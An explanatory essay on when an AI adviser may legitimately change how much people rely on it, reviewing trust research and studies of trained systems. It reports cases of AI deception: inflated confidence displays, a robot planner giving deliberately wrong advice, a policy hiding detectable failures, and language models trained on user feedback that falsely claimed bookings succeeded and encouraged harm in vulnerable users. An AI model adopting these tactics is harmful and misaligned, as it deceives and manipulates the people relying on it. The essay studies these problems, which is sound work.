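# Calibration or manipulation: when an AI adviser may legitimately change how much people rely on it

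## Reliance, trust and the ways an AI adviser changes them

An AI adviser is a computer system that offers a person an answer, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include a classifier that a doctor consults about a skin lesion and a chatbot that someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage. Such advice is now common. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate of more than 700 million weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance.

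The value of an AI adviser's advice depends on how often it is right and when people act on it. Designers can improve its accuracy, and they can also change how readily people act on it by showing higher confidence, adding an explanation, using a warmer tone or choosing when the advice appears. Some of these changes help people rely on the adviser when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which is calibration. Others would change people's reliance just as much if the adviser were guessing. Those look like manipulation, though it is hard to tell the two apart.

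### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The vocabulary comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which supplied the field's most common definition of trust, starts with the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. It also describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had already named these failures in 1997, calling excessive reliance misuse and the rejection of capable automation disuse.

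Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means following an adviser's output. Beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions and intentions influence behaviour, but trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they barely trust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 729 search results and kept only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics.

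Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, gave the field's most popular trust questionnaire to 1,485 people and found that two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a single scale running from one to the other. This distinction matters for design because lowering trust across the board prevents bad reliance only by preventing reliance in general, as Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. People need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on an AI in a particular case, which they can do while still having high trust in it.

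### When reliance is appropriate

Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) and most other recent work use the terms this way. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse.

"Better" can refer to the outcome of a decision or to the strategy behind it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu adopt this distinction from Fok and Weld in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person, unsure of the answer, follows the AI, which happens to be wrong this time. The decision was inappropriate judged by its outcome but appropriate judged by its strategy, because nobody could have known beforehand that the AI would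 be wrong. Intuition favors the second judgment. The definition of appropriate reliance above applies to strategies, while overreliance and underreliance describe single outcomes, so someone can rely appropriately and still overrely occasionally.

Calibration can describe either the adviser or the person relying on it. Confidence calibration means that the adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten are right. Reliance calibration means matching the person's reliance to the adviser's actual accuracy, case by case. An adviser that is right on 80 questions out of 100 and states 80% confidence every time has perfect confidence calibration, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone work out which 20 answers to doubt. Lee and See use a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes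 between levels of capability.

Trust can also match accuracy by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the polish will often be right to trust the system. But if somebody secretly degraded the model and left the interface alone, this user's trust would not change, so it was unwarranted even while the model deserved it. The definition comes with a test, which is to measure trust before and after changing the model's real ability. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it the system had earned. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* equates warranted trust with calibrated trust, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering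 Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted from appropriate trust and observes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The review's usage is more helpful here because it allows for an adviser that brings people to the right level of trust for the wrong reason.

### The levers

A lever is any feature of an adviser that changes reliance. Researchers have studied many of them, with very uneven results.

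- Displayed confidence can be a percentage or a phrase. Passi and colleagues report that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduce overreliance without ending it, and may also slow people down and lower their confidence in the system. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examines what happens when the displayed figure is wrong, including whether people notice.
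- Explanations are a blunt lever. In an experiment that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises, explanations alone raised reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Source citations, and visible inconsistencies within wrong explanations, went with less overreliance.
- Background facts from outside the adviser's training data cut agreement with wrong outputs from 61% to 47% in a study by Goyal and colleagues that Passi and colleagues review. The same facts raised people's confidence in their own judgement even when the facts were incorrect.
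- Tone includes warmth, the subject of *The Decision to Verify*, and flattery. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the other person was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in their transcripts.
- Fluency, length and speed work because users often treat them as signs of accuracy. The polish of an interface can do the same.
- The form of the exchange matters too. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a language model that discussed a question with people persuaded them far more often than a one-line hint giving the same answer.
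- Timing covers forced pauses and the order of events. Designers can make a person commit to an answer before the advice appears, a device known as a cognitive forcing function. Earlier experiments that Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, review found that it reduces overreliance.
- Disclosure covers what a person learns about the adviser beforehand, such as its overall accuracy or its known weaknesses. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK judge 15 AI readings of skin lesions after one of five introductions. Only the introduction that exposed the system's limitations reliably affected how well case-by-case trust matched performance.

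Changing how much people rely on an AI adviser is evidently easier than making their reliance more appropriate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a comparison of three interventions. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people had replaced overreliance with underreliance. Some participants even became more confident after making bad decisions.

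A method on this list can be used for more than one kind of influence. For example, showing a confidence figure can persuade people if the figure is true, or deceive them if it is false. Persuasion offers reasons or appeals that a person can weigh and reject. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion makes a person comply by threatening harm or taking away acceptable alternatives. Manipulation influences a person by illegitimate means, though philosophers disagree about what makes the means illegitimate.

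### One hundred questions, four versions of an adviser

A worked example shows why the boundary is hard to find. An adviser answers 100 questions. On the 50 where it is stronger, it states 90% confidence and gets 45 right. On the other 50, it states 70% confidence and gets 35 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The person it advises, working alone, gets 75% right in each half, an average of 37.5 answers per half.

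Someone who has only the adviser's figure to go on does best by following the advice in the strong half, which gives 45 right answers instead of 37.5, and ignoring it in the weak half, where following it would give 35 instead of 37.5. This policy gives 82.5 right answers in total, but it still includes five cases of overreliance, because five of the followed answers are wrong.

But this person is a sceptic who follows advice only when the display shows at least 95%. We can compare four versions of the adviser, all with the same underlying answers.

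| Version | Shown in the strong half | Shown in the weak half | The person follows | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest display | 90% | 70% | nothing | 75 |
| Stretched display | 97% | 80% | the strong half | 82.5 |
| Fixed display | 97% | 97% | everything | 80 |
| Honest display after practice | 90% | 70% | the strong half | 82.5 |

In the last version, the person has practised with feedback, seen how often the adviser is right, and learned to follow any advice above 75%.

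The honest display without practice gives the worst result, even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The person gets five more answers right with the fixed display, although its figure carries no information. This is because the adviser is right more often than the person overall, 80 times to 75, so anything that makes the person always follow it will help. Raees and Papangelis warn that a person who complies with an accurate system can score well without being able to tell good advice from bad. Here, the person loses 2.5 correct answers in the weak half because they can't tell the two apart.

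The stretched display in the example resembles one studied by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. People judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and census records, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice was right about 80% of the time, but people changed their answers in only about half the cases. The researchers used thousands of these interactions to build a model of how people respond to advice. They then searched for the distortion of the displayed confidence that the model predicted would produce the best final answers. Their formula multiplies the adviser's log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by one constant and adds another. Constants of about 1.55 and 0.07 would turn 90% into 97% and 70% into 80%, as in the example.

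The search produced a distortion that overstated the AI's confidence, and this raised new participants' final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the overstated figures than with the honest ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest viewing the change as a nudge, but they concede that "the AI can mislead the user" and say the method is not ready for practical use.

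Practice with feedback can also teach people how to interpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to guess whether an AI's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone, and told them after each guess whether they were right. Over 50 rounds, people with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct guesses in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and people with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. Many people (44%) failed to learn the pattern only when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that it was high when the answer was likely to be wrong.

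Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation, in which $c$ is the confidence the AI states and $v$ is the accuracy the person perceives:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the stated figure. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ believes the figure exactly as stated. After each round, $b$ rises if the AI did better than the person expected and falls if it did worse, and $w$ adjusts in a similar way. The sceptic in the 100-question example has $w=1$ and $b$ at about −1.85. This sceptic treats a stated 95% as 75%, which matches the sceptic's own accuracy and is therefore the point at which following the AI becomes worthwhile. A stated 90% is treated as 59%. Because the adviser is right nine times in ten when it states 90%, feedback keeps raising $b$, and when $b$ reaches zero, a stated 75% is enough to make following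 worthwhile. Among participants who faced the underconfident AI, $b$ rose by about the same amount, from 0.57 to 2.5, within their 50 rounds.

Not everyone starts out sceptical, however, and Li and Steyvers estimate that their participants initially overtrusted the AI slightly, treating a stated 50% as about 65%. People also need to find out the correct answers to learn in this way, and many real settings cannot supply them. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. With feedback after each conversation, people ended up following the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-right model lost this advantage, persuading people in 38% of cases, against 48% for the always-wrong one. In the skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues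 did not reveal the true diagnoses, and trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Where feedback is scarce, a designer may be tempted to use the stretched display, and can defend it on better grounds than improved results, because a false figure can give people a more accurate belief. By the equation above, an unpractised sceptic who sees 97% believes the adviser has an 84% chance of being right. The true chance is 90%, and the honest display would have left the same person believing it was 59%. This benefit disappears once people learn to take the figures at face value. Someone who has done so and is then shown the stretched display sees 80% in the weak half, follows the advice there too, and drops to 80 right answers.

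For the unpractised sceptic, though, the stretched display leads to the same decision on every question as honest figures do after practice. No score computed from those decisions and the correct answers could separate the two. Yet the person who practised has learned something true about the adviser, while the person shown the stretched display has acted on a number that somebody chose for its effect. If calibration and manipulation can produce the same outcomes, the difference between them must lie in the influence itself: whether it follows the adviser's accuracy, whether it exploits a bias, whether the person can still check the advice, or whether the person would accept the influence once told about it.

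## Why training for team results can teach a system to shape trust

An AI adviser can learn to influence people's reliance without anyone intending it. Training usually scores a system on its own answers, but a team reward scores the result that the person and the system reach together. In the 100-question example, the adviser's own score is 80 with every display, so training on that score favours none of them. The team's score ranges from 75 to 82.5, depending only on how the person relies on the adviser. If training rewards the team's score and can alter the display, it will tend to settle on a display that changes reliance.

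Some simple algebra shows why. For a group of similar questions, let $A$ be the chance that the advice is right, $H$ the chance that the person would be right alone, and $p$ the chance that the person follows the advice. The team is then right with probability

$$pA + (1-p)H = H + p(A-H)$$

Training can raise this figure by making the advice more accurate or by changing $p$. A higher $p$ helps where the adviser is better than the person, and a lower $p$ helps where it is worse. A team reward therefore favours reliance calibration, which is what a good adviser should bring about. But the formula includes only the value of $p$, not how the system changed it, so the system gets the same reward for a true explanation as for a false confidence figure if both change $p$ by the same amount.

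Some designers now openly optimise $p$. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes an estimate of $p$ in the training loss. The estimate uses the person's confidence and the AI's stated confidence to predict whether the person will accept advice that contradicts their first answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses a learned model of how written analyses affect people's decisions. The system combines the person's first answer with the AI's prediction into a target answer, then shows the analysis most likely to lead the person to it. Both methods aim to improve decisions by selecting messages for their predicted effect.

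A person's trust in an AI adviser carries over from one decision to the next. In the cycle that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes, a person decides alone, sees the AI's prediction and confidence, makes a final decision, then finds out what was right and updates their trust. Advice on one decision therefore affects how much the person relies on the AI in later ones, and a system that plans ahead can gain by managing trust. Engineers call this trust-aware planning. The planner treats trust as a hidden quantity, estimates it from the person's behaviour and chooses actions partly for their effect on it.

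Shaping trust can be innocent. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collected objects under a human supervisor and could ask for assistance. A policy that took trust into account performed better with real participants than the best policy that ignored it. The estimates also suggested that asking for help with hard objects could increase trust. A robot that asks for this help gives its supervisor accurate information about its limits. *When not to help* (2025) presents a method for planning when an AI should withhold advice, based on whether the person is currently following it.

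### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test for whether a system can gain from controlling something like trust. The test uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show cause and effect between three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the system chooses, structure nodes for facts about the world, and utility nodes for what training rewards.

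A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$ makes a difference to its reward. Formally, under every optimal policy and for some possible decision $d$,

$$E(R \mid o) \neq E(R_{X(d)} \mid o)$$

Here $E$ is the expected value, $R$ is the total reward and $o$ is what the system observes before deciding. $R_{X(d)}$ is the reward in an imagined case where $X$ takes the value that decision $d$ would have given it, while the system's actual decision determines everything else. If the two expectations differ, the decision affects the expected reward through $X$.

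Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. An adviser with a team reward has such a chain, because the advice affects trust, trust affects the person's decision, and that decision affects the reward. If the reward is the adviser's own accuracy, no chain of arrows leads from trust to the reward, so there is no incentive to control trust. The test uses only the arrows, so designers can apply it before they have any data but cannot use it to tell how strong an incentive is.

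Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy for a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. The prediction must exclude any effect that earlier posts had on the user.

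The equivalent for an adviser would be to score each piece of advice by what a person with a fixed level of trust would do with it. This removes the incentive to build trust by honest means as well as dishonest ones. An adviser trained this way would not be rewarded for offering the practice with feedback that helped the sceptic in the 100-question example.

### What an incentive leaves open

Many systems that nobody would call manipulative have an incentive to change someone's beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. The paper describes manipulation along four axes, one of which is incentives.

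- An incentive exists if influencing people increases the system's reward during training.
- Intent means that the system's behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how an action serves some objective. Carroll and colleagues make no claim about machine minds here. They want to separate systematic influence from accidents.
- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence that a person knows about and agrees to persuasion, and influence that a person knows about but does not agree to coercion.
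- Harm can mean that the person would have been better off without the influence. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia, and people disagree about whether that harms anyone.

A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to do so. It may have too little data or capacity, or training may settle on some other behaviour that works well enough. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that an untrained system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. A more realistic case is a language model that imitates manipulative passages in its training text. Its objective need not depend on any reader's response, although Carroll and colleagues would count the choice of training data as part of the incentive. They still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of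 the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and they think planning over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate.

### A robot that gives wrong advice on purpose

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a case of this. A person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, and meeting a threat without it harms the person's health. The combined penalty for lost time and health at a site with a threat is 61 points with gear and 110 without. At a safe site, it is 50 with gear and 6 without. The chance of a threat varies evenly between 0 and 1 across sites. The person has a rough intelligence report about each site, and an accurate robot has a much better estimate.

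Trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Average trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Correct advice adds 10 to $\alpha$, and incorrect advice adds 20 to $\beta$, because failures affect trust more than successes do. A distrustful person starts with $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 100$, an average trust of 0.33.

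The person follows the robot with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and goes by the intelligence report. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

The robot's planner uses one of these models to find the advice with the best expected result over the remaining sites. Under the disuse model, it gives its honest recommendation. Under the reverse psychology model, honest advice is still best for a trusting person, but a person with trust of 0.33 does the opposite of what the robot advises two times in three. Wrong advice therefore usually leads that person to the right action, and it also lowers their trust further, which makes them more likely to do the opposite next time. Very low trust becomes about as useful to the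 planner as very high trust. Because failures count double, low trust is quicker to reach than high trust, so the planner gives wrong advice even to some people whose trust is slightly above neutral.

Guo and colleagues ran each combination of settings 10,000 times. They also tested a trust-seeking reward, which adds a bonus whenever the advice proves right. The bonus falls from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last. The average mission scores and final trust levels below are for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

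| What the planner assumes a distrustful person does | What the person really does | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The opposite | The opposite | −768, trust 0.22 | −833, trust 0.35 |
| The opposite | Ignores the robot | −809, trust 0.22 | −763, trust 0.35 |
| Ignores the robot | Ignores the robot | −711, trust 0.48 | −713, trust 0.48 |
| Ignores the robot | The opposite | −878, trust 0.48 | −877, trust 0.48 |

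The final trust levels show how often the robot misled people. Threats are partly random, so even its best advice is right only about three times in four. Giving such advice at fifteen sites would raise average trust from 0.33 to about 0.48, the figure in the lower two rows. A final trust of 0.22 is roughly what the formula gives if the robot recommends the worse option at nearly every site.

If the person really does the opposite of what the system advises, this deception improves the team's score from −878 with honest advice to −768 with deliberately wrong advice. That is slightly better than the −798 the team gets when the same person starts with high trust. As with the stretched display, the team scores higher when the system influences the person in a way they would probably resent.

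The danger is clearest when the planner is wrong about the person. Someone who merely ignores a robot they distrust scores −711 when the planner models them correctly and −809 when it doesn't. The simulation's scoring implies that a person who always ignored the robot and relied on the intelligence report would average about −735. An accurate robot with a false model of its partner is therefore worse than no robot, because the person still sometimes follows advice that the planner expected them to reverse. This case has all four of Carroll and colleagues' features: the reward favours the influence, the robot plans it, the person doesn't know about it, and the person ends up worse off.

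People who distrust an adviser seldom reliably do the opposite of what it recommends, so this particular deception may be rare. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but they tested no participants. Their simulation is more useful for showing that the same reward can lead to honest or dishonest advice, depending on the model of human behaviour. The disuse model can even favour less trust as a way of calibrating reliance. When the planner treated the intelligence report as the better source, it assigned low trust a higher value than high trust because the team did better if the person ignored the robot.

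### When being right is not the only way to gain trust

The trust bonus only partly fixes the problem. When trust started at 0.33, the bonus raised final trust to 0.35, well short of the 0.48 that honest advice would have produced, so the robot was still often giving wrong advice. The wrong advice persisted at the last site, where there is no future trust to protect. The bonus reduced the score by 65 points when the planner correctly predicted opposition but recovered 46 points when that prediction was wrong, so it is most useful when the planner's model of the person may be mistaken.

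Its success also depends on the simulation's simplifying assumption that trust changes only when advice turns out right or wrong, so trust rises exactly when the advice is right. Guo and colleagues define the bonus as a reward for gaining trust, but calculate it from whether the advice matched the actual threat. They acknowledge that their account of trust is mainly about ability and leaves out benevolence and integrity.

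Even under this account, a system can protect trust by hiding its failures. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) found this in *ToP-ToM*, which uses a version of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and claims what they are, and a robot advises a simulated human teammate whether to challenge. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating. The teammate is programmed to tend to act against the advice when trust is low, so the study builds in Guo and colleagues' central assumption instead of testing it. But here the robot learned its policy from 8,000 recorded games in which it had given random advice.

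Trust changes only when the teammate challenges, because players turn the cards over only after a challenge. Suppose the opponent is honest and the robot recommends a challenge. A distrustful teammate declines, which is the right decision, and never finds out that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is cheating and the robot advises against a challenge, the distrustful teammate challenges anyway and sees from the cards that the advice was wrong.

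Yu and colleagues compared three policies. One rewarded only team performance, one always added a reward for trust, and one, which they called ToP-ToM, added that reward only when trust was low. They counted how often reverse psychology succeeded and how often the teammate made the right decision.

| Policy | Reverse psychology that the cards could expose | Reverse psychology that stayed hidden | Right decisions at low trust |
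| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Trust reward always | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Trust reward at low trust (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

ToP-ToM nearly eliminated the deception that the teammate could discover, but hidden deception was more than three times as common as under the performance-only policy. These are raw counts, and the policies didn't all spend the same amount of time at low trust, so the size of the change is uncertain. Yu and colleagues regard ToP-ToM as a good balance between trust and performance. But the trust reward penalised only visible mistakes, and the deception that remained was mostly the kind nobody would see. When trust was low, ToP-ToM also did worse than random advice, which led to the right decision 53% of the time.

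Outside these simulations, trust responds to much more than accuracy. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a delivery robot while doing another task. After a failure, the robot gave a short or long explanation, apologised and promised to improve, or denied responsibility. Long explanations repaired trust most effectively, but denial was best at preventing its loss. A planner that used the paper's model of trust and was rewarded for trust would therefore have an incentive to deny its failures. Mangalindan and colleagues present their work as a basis for policies that adjust trust in real time.

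Flattery can also increase trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a sycophantic model, which affirmed them uncritically, reported more trust in both its ability and its morality. The increased trust in its ability matters most here, because praise from a chatbot is no evidence that it is capable.

Suppose the adviser in the 100-question example also earns a bonus each time the person follows its answer, and a warmer tone can make the person follow every answer. With that tone, the person follows 50 more answers than under the best policy and gets 2.5 fewer right. If each bonus is worth more than a twentieth of a right answer, training will favour the warm tone despite the worse result.

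One way to avoid this is to give the bonus for accurate advice rather than for trust. Guo and colleagues' formula does nearly this, but the approach needs a record of what was right. The system could also still raise the team's score by using a warmer tone to make a sceptic follow its advice more often. An earlier experiment with people, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that maximising trust alone may not improve a team's performance.

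### Language models trained on users' reactions

Chatbot developers often have no record of whether the chatbot's advice was right. Nobody reports whether its advice about a mortgage worked out, for example, so a developer who wants to reward good results may reward the user's favourable reaction instead. Unlike a team reward, which favours influence that improves decisions, a reward for approval favours influence that pleases the user.

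In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how such a reward changes a model's behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour and political questions.

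Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations with users who were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this second setup was unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then gave better ratings.

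The researchers then made most users in the conversations about personal problems reward good advice and a few reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with everyone else. Training on paid evaluators' ratings can also teach a model to mislead, but it allows less targeting of individuals because evaluators usually give the model no such clues.

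The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to improve the conversations about personal problems, even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference from the original model.

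These results come from simulated users with weaknesses that the researchers had written in. The results show that training can find an existing weakness, but not how many real people have it. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and training over longer conversations was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two turns.

Meta has since tried a similar reward on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers used the model's predictions as a training reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart reward a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a larger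 weight increased them by 28%.

The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell at both weights. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and models trained too heavily on this signal began repeatedly closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues did not measure whether the tone made people follow advice more often, so they did not show that it manipulated reliance. But training on real users' reactions did change the model's tone, which could affect reliance, without making its answers more helpful.

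Developers can avoid experimenting on the public by training with simulated users, but the model of human behaviour may again be wrong. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares AI agents trained with a predictable simulated user and with a more varied one. The agent trained with the predictable user learned the simulator's quirks, so it earned higher rewards sooner while its real competence declined. More variety reduced the problem. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the equivalent error made an accurate robot harmful.

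*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to avoid depending on a detailed model of the person. It learns from records of earlier interactions which combinations of case and presentation lead to good final results. For each new case, it decides whether to consult a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It can adapt to a new cost of consulting people, or a new measure of error, without retraining. Gao and colleagues tested it on data including radiologists' recorded interactions with AI.

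Their system treats each case separately, so it cannot plan to build or lower trust over time as Guo and colleagues' robot did. It can still exploit whatever trust a person already has. It may show the person a cautionary warning or an altered confidence score, and it chooses between them by their expected effect on the final result, regardless of whether the message is true.

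## Whether the influence follows the adviser's actual accuracy

People gain from relying on an adviser only when it is right, so one way to tell calibration from manipulation is to check whether the influence follows the adviser's accuracy. This criterion contains three tests, and an influence can pass some and fail others.

- The selectivity test: people end up relying more on the adviser when it is right than when it is wrong.
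- The sensitivity test: the influence would weaken if the adviser became less accurate.
- The truth test: what the adviser states about itself, such as a confidence figure, is true.

Researchers can check selectivity by counting which advice people followed. To check sensitivity, they have to make the adviser better or worse and see whether people respond, as in the test of warranted trust described earlier. Benk and Sokol call this the typical way to test whether trust in an AI is appropriate (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). The truth test needs no human participants, only a record of what the adviser stated and how often it was right.

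### An adviser that gets worse

Suppose a faulty update damages the adviser in the 100-question example. In the half where it used to get 45 of 50 questions right, it now gets 30, and its internal estimate of its accuracy there falls from 90% to 60%. Nothing changes in the other half, where it still gets 35 right. The person working alone would still get 37.5 right in each half.

The honest display now shows 60% in the damaged half. The formula that stretched 90% to 97% turns 60% into about 67%. The fixed display still shows 97%.

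| Version | Right answers before the update | Right answers after it | Selectivity | Sensitivity | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest display | 75 | 75 | Fails | No influence to weaken | Passes |
| Stretched display | 82.5 | 75 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Fixed display | 80 | 65 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Honest display after practice | 82.5 | 75 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

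Before the update, the person using the stretched display followed 45 of the adviser's 80 right answers (56%) and 5 of its 20 wrong ones (25%), which is why the display passes the selectivity test. The person who had practised with the honest display did the same. After the update, both stopped following the advice and got 75 answers right on their own. The person with the fixed display followed all the advice and got 65 right, ten fewer than they would have got alone.

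Only the truth test separates the stretched display from honest figures after practice. The stretched display passes the sensitivity test only because the adviser's internal estimate fell along with its accuracy. If the estimate had stayed at 90%, the stretched display would still show 97% and the honest one 90%. Both people would keep following the damaged half, and get 67.5 right answers in total, until they learned from feedback that its accuracy had fallen. A failed sensitivity test therefore doesn't prove that anyone tried to manipulate people, because an adviser can also be honestly mistaken about its own accuracy.

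### How researchers built a stretched display

To produce their overstated figures, Vodrahalli and colleagues had each participant answer 32 two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale. The ends of the scale stood for the two answers, and the midpoint meant complete uncertainty. A marker then showed the advice and its confidence, and the participant could move the pointer again. Greater confidence increased the payment for a right answer and reduced it for a wrong one. Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but they never learned whether a particular answer was right. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and less confident on hard questions.

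The researchers used these records to fit a two-stage model of human behaviour. The activation stage predicts whether a person will respond to the advice, meaning that they move the pointer noticeably. The integration stage predicts how far they will move it if they do. Each stage is a small neural network that uses the person's first answer, the advice and personal details such as age, education and opinion of AI. On data held back from training, the integration stage explained 73% of the variation in how people moved the pointer.

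The next step was to change the displayed confidence. Let $A$ be the log-odds of the adviser's honest confidence, with its sign showing which of the two answers the adviser favours. The display then shows

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the honest confidence, and $\beta$ sets a minimum. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the display is honest. With $\beta = 1$, advice barely better than a coin toss appears with 73% confidence. The formula never changes which answer the adviser recommends, and a more confident answer always looks more confident.

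Finally, the researchers chose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left[(1-q_i)\,L(r_i, y_i) + q_i\,L(\hat r_i, y_i)\right]$$

For each record $i$, $q_i$ is the predicted chance that the person responds, $r_i$ is their first answer, $\hat r_i$ is their predicted answer if they respond, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The function $L$ penalises wrong answers, especially confident ones. The display affects both $q_i$ and $\hat r_i$, but the objective does not penalise a false figure.

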